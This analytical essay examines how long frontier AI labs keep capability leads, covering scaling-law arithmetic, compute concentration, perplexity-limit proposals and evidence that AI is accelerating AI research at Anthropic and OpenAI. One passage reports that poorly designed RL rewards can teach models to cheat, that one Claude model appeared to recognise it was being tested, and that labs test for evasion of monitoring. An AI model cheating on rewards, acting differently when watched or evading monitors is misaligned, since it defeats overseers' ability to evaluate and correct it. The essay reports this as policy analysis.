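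So OpenAI almost certainly had its own proof before it saw Anthropic's. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (miho, 2026) calls the two proofs independent, which seems right for the mathematics. It is less clear whether each lab chose the problem and the timing independently. OpenAI may have had a finished proof for days and published it because Anthropic had gone first, or it may have hurried to finish. The proofs were published four hours apart, but the discoveries could have been much further apart, with either lab first.

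Both labs had earlier announced on the same day, October 26, that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 27-year-old conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Two such coincidences within a month make chance a poor explanation for the timing and suggest that the labs coordinate, watch each other or hold results until a rival moves.

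OpenAI has acted on rumours before. It started work on the Navier–Stokes problem on September 1, after its researchers heard that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). It announced a solution a week later. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related equations with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. If this is true, OpenAI borrowed their approach and solved the harder problem first. Even if it is false, a rumour led OpenAI to spend millions of dollars on the problem.

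These cases suggest that the two labs' best unreleased models are close in mathematics. Anthropic used an internal version of Claude for VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI used an unreleased model for Navier–Stokes. But only Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, and only OpenAI published the exponent of matrix multiplication, a day after VP ≠ VNP. These differences may reflect which problems each lab gave its agents more than what its models could do. No third lab published a proof of VP ≠ VNP on the day the first appeared, which fits the idea that only two labs are at the front.

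### What past lags can predict

Past leads are a reasonable guide to how long a lead from the next ordinary release will last. If a frontier lab releases a clearly better model and nothing else about the industry changes, a rival will probably match it within about four months. Open-weight developers will probably need four to nine months, and longer for work that benchmarks measure badly.

Leads from a new kind of model are harder to predict. GPT-4's lead was the longest in the table, but it came when several of the labs that later rivaled it were very young or did not yet exist. Cloutier and colleagues have data on only three eras, too few to tell whether another jump like the one to reasoning models would give its inventor a lead of a few months or a year.

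The capability gap also depends on how fast models are improving, so a forecast of the lag alone doesn't predict it. The top ECI score rose from about 159 in April 2026 to about 174 in late November, or about 2 points a month, compared with 1.3 a month over the previous two years. At the newer rate, a rival four months behind trails by 8 points, up from 5 at the older rate. Comparing scores from such distant dates is risky, though, because Epoch keeps changing the tests.

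The number of serious rivals also matters, because the first one to catch up ends the lead. Suppose each rival takes 10 months on average to catch up, independently of the others, and is equally likely to succeed in any month. The first would then catch up after an average of 2 months if there were five rivals, but 10 months if there were only one. Google, xAI and DeepSeek each ended one of the leads in the table, so past leads were short partly because several companies were close enough to catch up. If only Anthropic and OpenAI remain at the front, a setback at one of them could give the other a much longer lead than any since GPT-4.

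All of these counts also depend on labs releasing their best models. In November 2026, Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. If others do the same, public scores will stop rising while unreleased models improve, and a rival could appear to catch up with a lab whose lead is growing.

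## Does more computing power buy a lasting gap?

Leads since GPT-4 have been short, but several companies could afford to compete during that time. A developer that outspent the rest by a wide enough margin might keep a lead for much longer. That depends on how much models improve with more compute, and on how many companies can keep paying for it.

### The scaling law

The unpredictability of text puts a floor, L₀, under a language model's loss. The rest of the loss is the reducible error, which falls as a power of compute:

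reducible error = A · C^(−α)

C is the compute that goes into training, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a version with A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L₀ = 1.7. With 10²⁴ calculations the reducible error is about 0.20, with 10²⁵ it is 0.14, and with 10²⁶ it is 0.10. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining reducible error, so halving that error takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

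The exponent is small, so returns diminish quickly. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that cheap models will end up nearly as good as expensive ones. They compare a frontier developer with a "meek" one that never spends more than $1,000 on training. Both benefit from better chips (1.4 times as much calculation per dollar each year) and better algorithms (2.8 times as much from each calculation). The frontier developer also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. After t years the difference in loss is

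A(3.9ᵗC₀)^(−α) − A(14ᵗC₀)^(−α)

where C₀ is the compute that $1,000 bought at the start, about 10²⁰ calculations. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the difference between them must shrink too, after rising for the first few years.

| Years | Frontier developer's spending compared with its rival's | Difference in loss | Rival's reducible error compared with the frontier's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 to 1 | 0.12 | 1.2 to 1 |
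| 3 | 46 to 1 | 0.20 | 1.8 to 1 |
| 10 | 340,000 to 1 | 0.09 | 7 to 1 |
| 20 | 110 billion to 1 | 0.01 | 52 to 1 |

The difference peaks after about 3.3 years, or about ten years under an older estimate of the scaling law, with α at 0.057. Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which model predicts it better, with a 5% chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 words or word fragments in year 3 and about 220 in year 20.

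The last column of the table follows from the same formula but supports the opposite conclusion, since the cheap model's error keeps growing as a multiple of the frontier model's. The example also couldn't run for 20 years in reality, because by then the frontier developer would be spending about $110 trillion on a training run, roughly the world's annual economic output.

People who only want to run a model catch up faster than people who want to train one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at a fixed price per word, the effective size of the model a user can run grows ninefold a year, and a model ten times as large corresponds to about 100 times as much training compute. Their evidence from real models is mixed. Models in a fixed price range closed in on the best ones on a test of knowledge and reasoning, but among models of a fixed size, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap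 looked constant or widening.

### Gaps that close and gaps that don't

Most of the same researchers returned to the question in July 2026. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* shows that the earlier conclusion depends on the choice of measure. Let P(C) be a model's performance with effective compute C, on any measure that changes smoothly and never gets worse with more compute. One developer's effective compute grows by a factor b each year and another's by a smaller factor a, where both are above 1. A measure is "meek" if, for every such pair and every starting point C₀,

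P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

and "mighty" otherwise.

According to the first theorem, any measure with an upper limit is meek. If P(C) ≤ M for all C, the difference above goes to zero, because a quantity that never falls as C grows and can't exceed M must approach some level, and both developers approach the same one.

The second theorem covers measures with no upper limit. Such a measure is meek if and only if

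P(C) / log log C → 0 as C → ∞

provided that the slope of P against log log C eventually moves in only one direction. In words, the gap closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. That is extraordinarily slow. Going from 10²⁴ calculations to 10⁴⁸ raises log log C by only 0.69. A measure that grows exactly as fast as log log C leaves a constant gap of log(log b / log a), and one that grows like log C leaves a gap that widens forever. The paper also proves that a measure is meek under exponential growth in compute exactly when it is meek under growth as a power of time, so a moderate slowdown in spending would delay convergence without changing which gaps close.

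The same ability can be meek or mighty depending on how we measure it. A chess program's win rate is meek because it can't exceed 100%, and a cheap phone can now beat the world champion as reliably as a data centre can. But the program's strength rating may have no ceiling, and extra strength still decides who wins a match between two programs. A test score is also meek, while the number of nines in a system's reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) is mighty because it rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute.

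### A rival with a tenth of the compute

Most contenders don't have fixed budgets. They grow along with the leader but stay smaller. Suppose a rival always has a tenth of the leader's compute and uses the same methods. With α at 0.155, its reducible error compared with the leader's is

(C/10)^(−α) / C^(−α) = 10^0.155 ≈ 1.43

so it makes about 43% more errors, however large both of them become. (For small error rates, the chance of failing a task is roughly proportional to the reducible loss.) The next table applies this to jobs with many steps, where a single failure ruins the whole job.

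| Leader's failures per 1,000 steps | Rival's failures per 1,000 steps | Longest job the leader finishes half the time | Longest job the rival finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.3 | 69 steps | 48 steps |
| 1 | 1.43 | 693 steps | 485 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.143 | 6,930 steps | 4,850 steps |

The difference in failures shrinks from 4.3 per 1,000 steps to 0.04, while the difference in job length grows from 21 steps to about 2,000. The ratio is 1.43 in every row. Moving down one row takes almost three million times as much effective compute, which would take between six and seven years to reach if compute grew tenfold a year.

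The absolute difference matters when a job is short, a person checks the result, or a certain level of ability is good enough. An engineer who reviews an assistant's code every few hours will care less and less which model wrote it. The same is true of some dangers. If one model can guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, it hardly matters that another could do so slightly more reliably, and cheap models will eventually reach that threshold too.

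The ratio matters when nobody checks the work for a long time, or when errors add up over millions of users. In a contest with one winner, such as a bid for a contract, even a tiny advantage can decide the outcome. Automated research is closer to these cases than to the first group, because it consists of long projects and the labs compete with each other.

The calculation for long jobs assumes that steps fail independently and that nothing repairs a failure. Agents that notice and fix their own mistakes can finish much longer jobs, so a rival with a better way of catching errors could make up for having fewer chips.

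A deficit in compute also translates into a time lag. If the leader has k times as much compute, both use the same methods, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the rival reaches the leader's present level after

lag = log k / log g years

If the growth rate g is 10, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be one year behind, and a lab with half would be less than four months behind. The Chinese labs' average lag of seven months would imply that they have about a quarter of the American labs' computing power, but Abiri put the American advantage in infrastructure at about tenfold in early 2025. The lag may be shorter than a tenfold gap implies because Chinese labs put a larger share of their chips into their best models, or because they gain more from the leaders' methods and outputs than they lose by having to find methods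 of their own.

A rival that keeps a constant share of the leader's compute therefore never catches up through scaling, but it doesn't fall further behind in time either. If capability is measured on a scale that rises with the logarithm of compute, the gap also stays the same, so the lead is durable by the definition used here but not a runaway lead.

### How much of the frontier was compute

All this assumes that developers share their methods. *Is there "Secret Sauce'' in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested that assumption on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It explains each model's score y on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, with a regression:

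ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period + company + remainder

The period term measures progress that all developers share, and the company term measures how much better one developer does than others with the same compute. The estimate of β is 0.79, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute.

Across all the models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores. Differences between companies, the "secret sauce", explain 14–18% in the study's headline estimate and up to 34% in some subsamples. Almost half of the variation in the full sample remains unexplained. Even within one company, some models are about 40 times as compute-efficient as others, which suggests that training a good model involves a lot of trial and error.

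Compute looks far more important at the frontier. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, scored 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last, scored 85%. Training compute rose almost 5,000-fold between them, while shared progress in algorithms contributed only a factor of 7.5. The study attributes 80–90% of frontier performance to compute, with the share rising from 77% for Llama 2 70B to 88% for GPT-4.5.

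This result explains why the best models score so much higher than small or old ones, but it doesn't show that compute explains 80–90% of the difference between, say, Anthropic and OpenAI. Two labs with equal compute could still differ entirely because of their methods. The regression can't show whether they do, because its estimates of the company effect for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to rule out zero advantage over small developers. Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest measured advantages, each equivalent to about 60 times as much compute, and the study finds such advantages more in small, efficient models than at the frontier.

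The data also end just as labs were changing how they made progress. The study leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their scores depend partly on compute used while answering. Adding them left compute as the main factor but made it less dominant. Leaving them out means the study measures the slower route to progress. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its capabilities index rose by 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

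### OpenAI's yardstick and Anthropic's reply

In late 2026 the two leading labs released figures relevant to the newer route. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to predict text. Pachocki proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and to set common limits, and that they promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

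Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's loss on OpenAI's test code is 0.761, so its perplexity is 2.14. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations each time.

Small differences in loss compound over a long text. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732, which is 0.029 lower than Astra's. On average, it assigns each word or symbol 3% more probability than Astra does, so it assigns a typical passage of 1,000 words or symbols about four trillion times as much.

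The size of that lead is hard to estimate because nobody knows where the floor lies. Assuming α = 0.155, with a floor of 0.5, the drop from 0.761 to 0.732 would remove 11% of the reducible error and take about twice as much effective compute. With a floor of 0.7, the same drop would remove almost half of the reducible error and take more than 60 times as much.

OpenAI's models barely improved in text-prediction loss over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, which was larger (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). Nearly all of the progress in that period therefore came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Pretraining then improved quickly in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested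 the models on a small amount of text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and explaining what loss doesn't measure. The clearest evidence came from OpenAI's models, which Anthropic had scored on its internal version of the Epoch index. The figures are in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

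| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. The secret-sauce study uses GPT-4.5 to show how compute drives the frontier. By Anthropic's measure, however, GPT-4.5 was weaker than o1, which OpenAI had built on a much less powerful base model and released almost three months earlier.

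Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss would be easy to game. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer could raise the measured loss at little cost, for instance by changing how it ends a training run. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity on ordinary text.

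Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. Among four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretraining misbehaved less in Anthropic's automated tests. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to realise it was being tested. Instead, Kaplan would track loss alongside scores for finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

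A shared limit would let followers catch up with the leader in pretraining, but not necessarily in anything else. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal but warn that labs would keep discovering better algorithms they weren't allowed to use. If a lab then broke the agreement, or the limit was lifted, the lab with the most hidden algorithms could jump ahead.

### Smaller training runs than outsiders thought

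On the day of Kaplan's reply, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people had overestimated the company's compute use. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and some took far less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, which amounts to claiming that it has some techniques its peers lack.

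In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" does not rule out the largest models, such as Claude Fable, having used more. If they did, the most advanced models may still depend on big training runs.

The disclosure is hard to reconcile with the secret-sauce study, which put GPT-4.5's training compute at 10^27.6, about 40 times the level that most 2026 Claude models stayed below. That number is an outsider's estimate and may be much too high. The study's main result holds when its researchers exclude such estimates. But if both figures are roughly right, algorithms improved so much in a year and a half that compute per training run is no longer a good indicator of who is ahead.

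Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ calculations in a single training run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning, as 机器之心 reports. On this view, spending on compute gives a lab a lead indirectly, by helping it develop better algorithms, and the lead lasts only as long as the lab can keep those algorithms to itself.

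### Who can pay

If a data-centre chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations costs about $140 million. Hundreds of companies and most governments could afford that. DeepSeek put the cost of the final run for V3, R1's base model, at only $5.6 million.

The final training run is a small part of the cost, though. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion for research and development. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments and models the company never released. A newcomer with $140 million could repeat a known training method but not afford the research that produced it.

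Ownership of large clusters is concentrated. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that companies held 80% of the computing power in their sample, up from 40% in 2019. About 75% of the total was in the United States and 15% in China. The largest system, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, and its hardware cost about $7 billion. The cost of the leading system had doubled every year and would reach about $200 billion by 2030 if that trend continued.

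In early 2026 Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, mostly on data centres and chips. Alphabet, Google's parent, expected $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. China's Alibaba had promised about $53 billion over three years, which is what Amazon expected to spend in a little over three months. American export controls also limit which chips Alibaba can buy.

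OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, but by February 2026 the company was giving investors a target of about $600 billion by 2030, according to CNBC. In late 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips and to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Google, which owns shares in Anthropic, therefore also supplies one of its main competitors.

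By these figures, about seven American companies can afford to compete at the frontier. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft can pay out of their profits, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI need large amounts of outside money. A few Chinese companies could join them if they could get enough chips. Yet by late November only Anthropic and OpenAI had the leading public models, and neither owns nearly as many chips as Google or Amazon. A large supply of compute seems to be necessary to compete, but it has not been enough to put a company in the lead.

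Differences in compute among the seven companies are probably too small to create a long lead by themselves. At the growth rates used earlier, even a lab with twice its rival's compute would be less than four months ahead. The gap between these companies and everyone else is much larger, and it will widen if the cost of a leading cluster keeps doubling every year.

The number of contenders could also fall for financial reasons. The four cloud companies could keep building for years even if investors lost interest in AI. OpenAI and Anthropic would find that harder, so a funding shortage might hurt the two leaders before it hurt the companies chasing them.

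## How much AI speeds up AI research, and for whom

OpenAI and Anthropic may be ahead of companies with more chips partly because their own models now do much of their research. If so, each new generation of models could help them widen their lead. People often confuse how much code AI writes, how much work each researcher gets done, how many experiments a lab runs, and how fast its models improve. A lab gets further ahead only if its models improve faster than its rivals' models.

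### What OpenAI counted

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that does well-defined research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the ratio doesn't measure how much the agents achieved. Until June the agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customers' prices, and one in ten used more than $7,000.

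The programmer Simon Willison noticed that the median figure rose from about $150 to about $600 in a few weeks, starting in late July. OpenAI was already running experiments with Astra-class models by then, and customers didn't get GPT-6 Astra until around the start of September, so early access to Astra is a plausible cause. But the figure would also rise without any extra work if the newer model costs more per word.

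In the same period, Thibault Sottiaux said Astra had moved some plans forward by six months. He was talking about product launches, so his remark isn't evidence that the next model is six months ahead.

In August, OpenAI's active experimenters ran more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI did not say how large the increase was, and it notes that its compute also grew a lot in that time. The agents still needed supervision. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote.

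### From code to better models

Suppose a research project takes 20 working days. The researcher spends 8 days writing code and 2 deciding what to test and reading the results, and waits 10 days for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, coding takes 1 day and the project takes 13, so the researcher finishes about 1.5 times as many projects. If better algorithms account for half of all progress and growing compute for the other half, as *AI 2027* assumes, the lab's models improve only about 1.3 times as fast.

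The researcher could start a second project while waiting for the first. That helps if the lab has spare chips, but if the chips are already busy, extra experiments only lengthen the queue. AI could then speed up progress only by choosing better experiments or reducing the compute each one needs.

In this example the researcher writes only 1.5 times as much code, rather than eight times as much, because there are only 1.5 times as many projects to write it for. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, points out that when other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. Here the limit is 20/12, or about 1.7 times, even if coding takes no time.

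Anthropic's engineers went far beyond such a limit. *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code. So either the rest of the engineers' work also became much faster, or much of the new code was for things they would once have skipped. There is some evidence for the second explanation. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

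OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other obstacles shrink. On August 7 the company restricted work on Astra for security reasons. In the following week the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, which suggests that compute is already scarce. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster coding mainly moves the pressure onto hardware and onto checking results.

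But labour was a constraint too. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. If some of those ideas took little compute to test, AI would have produced progress without any more chips.

AI could also ease the shortage by picking better experiments. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had Claude models suggest the next step. A separate Claude judge, shown how the session turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher about 20% of the time. So the models can often improve on a bad decision, but they are not yet better than the researchers overall.

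### Surveys and levels of automation

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and there is good reason to distrust such answers. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

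Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, covers AI's share of research, the oversight of agents and the use of compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company measured AI's share by drawing about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and chat messages and grouping them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude graded AI's involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy.

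By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. Because these are shares of tasks, the remaining 74% could still take most of the time or determine most of the progress. A Claude model also did the grading, and Epoch AI found that models rate their own output above better human work.

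### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, compute, staffing and the use of AI. They could see the scores of unreleased models but did not try the models.

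METR found that Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but some disagreed, and the team said it would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

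METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one of them named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on hidden material. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, which makes its judgement more credible than the company's own. Anthropic's interests were mixed. It was preparing to sell shares to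 the public, which gave it a reason to look fast, but its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down.

Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. In August it said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its progress. The confidential version of the same document put the best estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

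METR's data could be accurate without research having become twice as fast. The public models alone are consistent with Anthropic making one big jump with its large Mythos model and then continuing at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits the data well. In that case, the jump might have come from a bigger model rather than faster research.

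Progress also sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, without much help from AI. Epoch AI dates that change on its public index to April 2024. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so the earlier change can't explain most of the new one. But Anthropic didn't release its first reasoning model until February 2025. That may be one reason its progress was slow for part of the baseline period, which makes the later speed-up look larger.

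### How the AI Futures Project got 1.7

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, based its November 2026 update mainly on METR's two numbers. If progress is 2 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of that on a logarithmic scale, then AI alone speeds it up by

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

which matches the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues give. The estimate inherits all the uncertainty in METR's. With the same 80%, a total speed-up of 1.3 would mean that AI contributes 1.2, and a total of 3 would mean 2.4.

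The figure shocked the forecasters who produced it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thinks people who were should ask why their earlier estimates were so low.

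Lifland and colleagues extended several trends to forecast when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. One method starts from METR's estimate, another from what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity, and a third from Anthropic's index of automation, so an error in what one company reported could affect nearly all of the forecasts. Their broad agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

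A 1.7-fold speed-up in model progress also implies a far larger speed-up in people's work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.)

1. If models improve twice as fast and compute grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Suppose labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same chips, labour must then increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
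3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep increasing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that AI now has to make researchers about 10 times as fast.

In informal polls at Anthropic in October, staff estimated their speed-up at 12 times on average. Cotra finds the match striking, but people voted by clicking emoji in a chat program, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The square root is a bigger weakness because it assumes that researchers can always make up for missing chips by thinking harder. In the earlier example, where every project waits ten days for its experiments, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the number of projects, and models would improve at most 1.5 times as fast.

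Other estimates of how much faster people would have to work to double the pace of progress vary widely.

| Source | Speed-up of people's work needed to double model progress |
|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt | About 5 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | About 8 times |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 times at first, perhaps 10 now |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 times |

The first two figures come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The last is Greenblatt's reading of Anthropic's statement that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported. Greenblatt considers that requirement far too high. A 12-fold gain would have fallen far short of doubling progress by Anthropic's April estimate, but would have been more than enough by Greenblatt's. Productivity surveys therefore can't be used to determine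 how fast models are improving.

### Do rivals get the same help?

Labs can have a finished model for months before customers get it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. For Astra, the gap was at least six weeks, counting from the July experiments. Those experiments don't show when ordinary staff could start using the model, which is the date that matters most for research. METR obtained those dates for Anthropic's models, including some the company never released.

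Unreleased models seem to be far ahead of public ones when a lab has a new generation, but only slightly ahead between generations. By dprkay's reading of METR's graph, two unreleased models scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models of the same date, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. Another unreleased model scored much better, and dprkay guesses that it belongs to the larger Mythos family.

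Once a model is on sale, price doesn't stop big competitors from using it. A lab with 1,000 researchers who each used $600 of AI a day would pay about $150 million a year, much less than the billions that Meta reportedly spends on Claude.

How much a rival gains from buying the leader's models depends on how far behind it is. Suppose the leader sells each model three months after its own staff get it. A rival one month behind already has a better model of its own, so it gains little. A rival ten months behind can buy a model seven months ahead of its own. The leader had no model that good to help it at the same stage, so the rival can make the same progress faster than the leader did. Sales therefore help companies like Meta narrow the gap, but they barely affect the race between Anthropic and OpenAI.

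But buying the model isn't enough to get the full benefit. Liberty argues that the advantage is the quality of the model multiplied by how well a company uses it. Some of that skill is public. Benaich (2026), in *The State of AI Report 2026*, describes Andrej Karpathy's free program autoresearch, in which an agent edits training code, runs five-minute experiments all night on one graphics chip and keeps the changes that work. Anthropic evidently thinks it knows something more valuable, since it said its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If it is right, a rival with the same model and chips would still be slower, at least until the information leaked.

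METR found that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic's models, but only 1.4 times as fast when it included models from all developers. This could mean that Anthropic is pulling away from the others, but METR suggests that the index may instead have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic was also behind OpenAI for most of 2024 and 2025, and a lab that is catching up improves faster than the frontier by definition. The two labs' best public models were level by late November 2026, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have had a lead that compounded for a year.

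### A test for a compounding lead

A doubling at one lab says nothing about leads if its closest rival has doubled its pace too. What matters is the ratio between the two labs' rates of progress. If the leader moves r times as fast as the rival for m months, the rival falls behind by another m(r − 1) months of work at its own pace. Two equal labs might separate like this:

| Half-year | Leader's pace compared with the rival's | Months added to the lag | Total lag in months |
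|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Second | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Third | 1.7 | 4.2 | 7.8 |

The rising ratio is important because a steady ratio of 1.4 would also lengthen the lag, but might only reflect the leader having more chips or better staff. If AI is making the lead compound, the ratio should rise as the lead grows, even when the two labs have similar amounts of compute.

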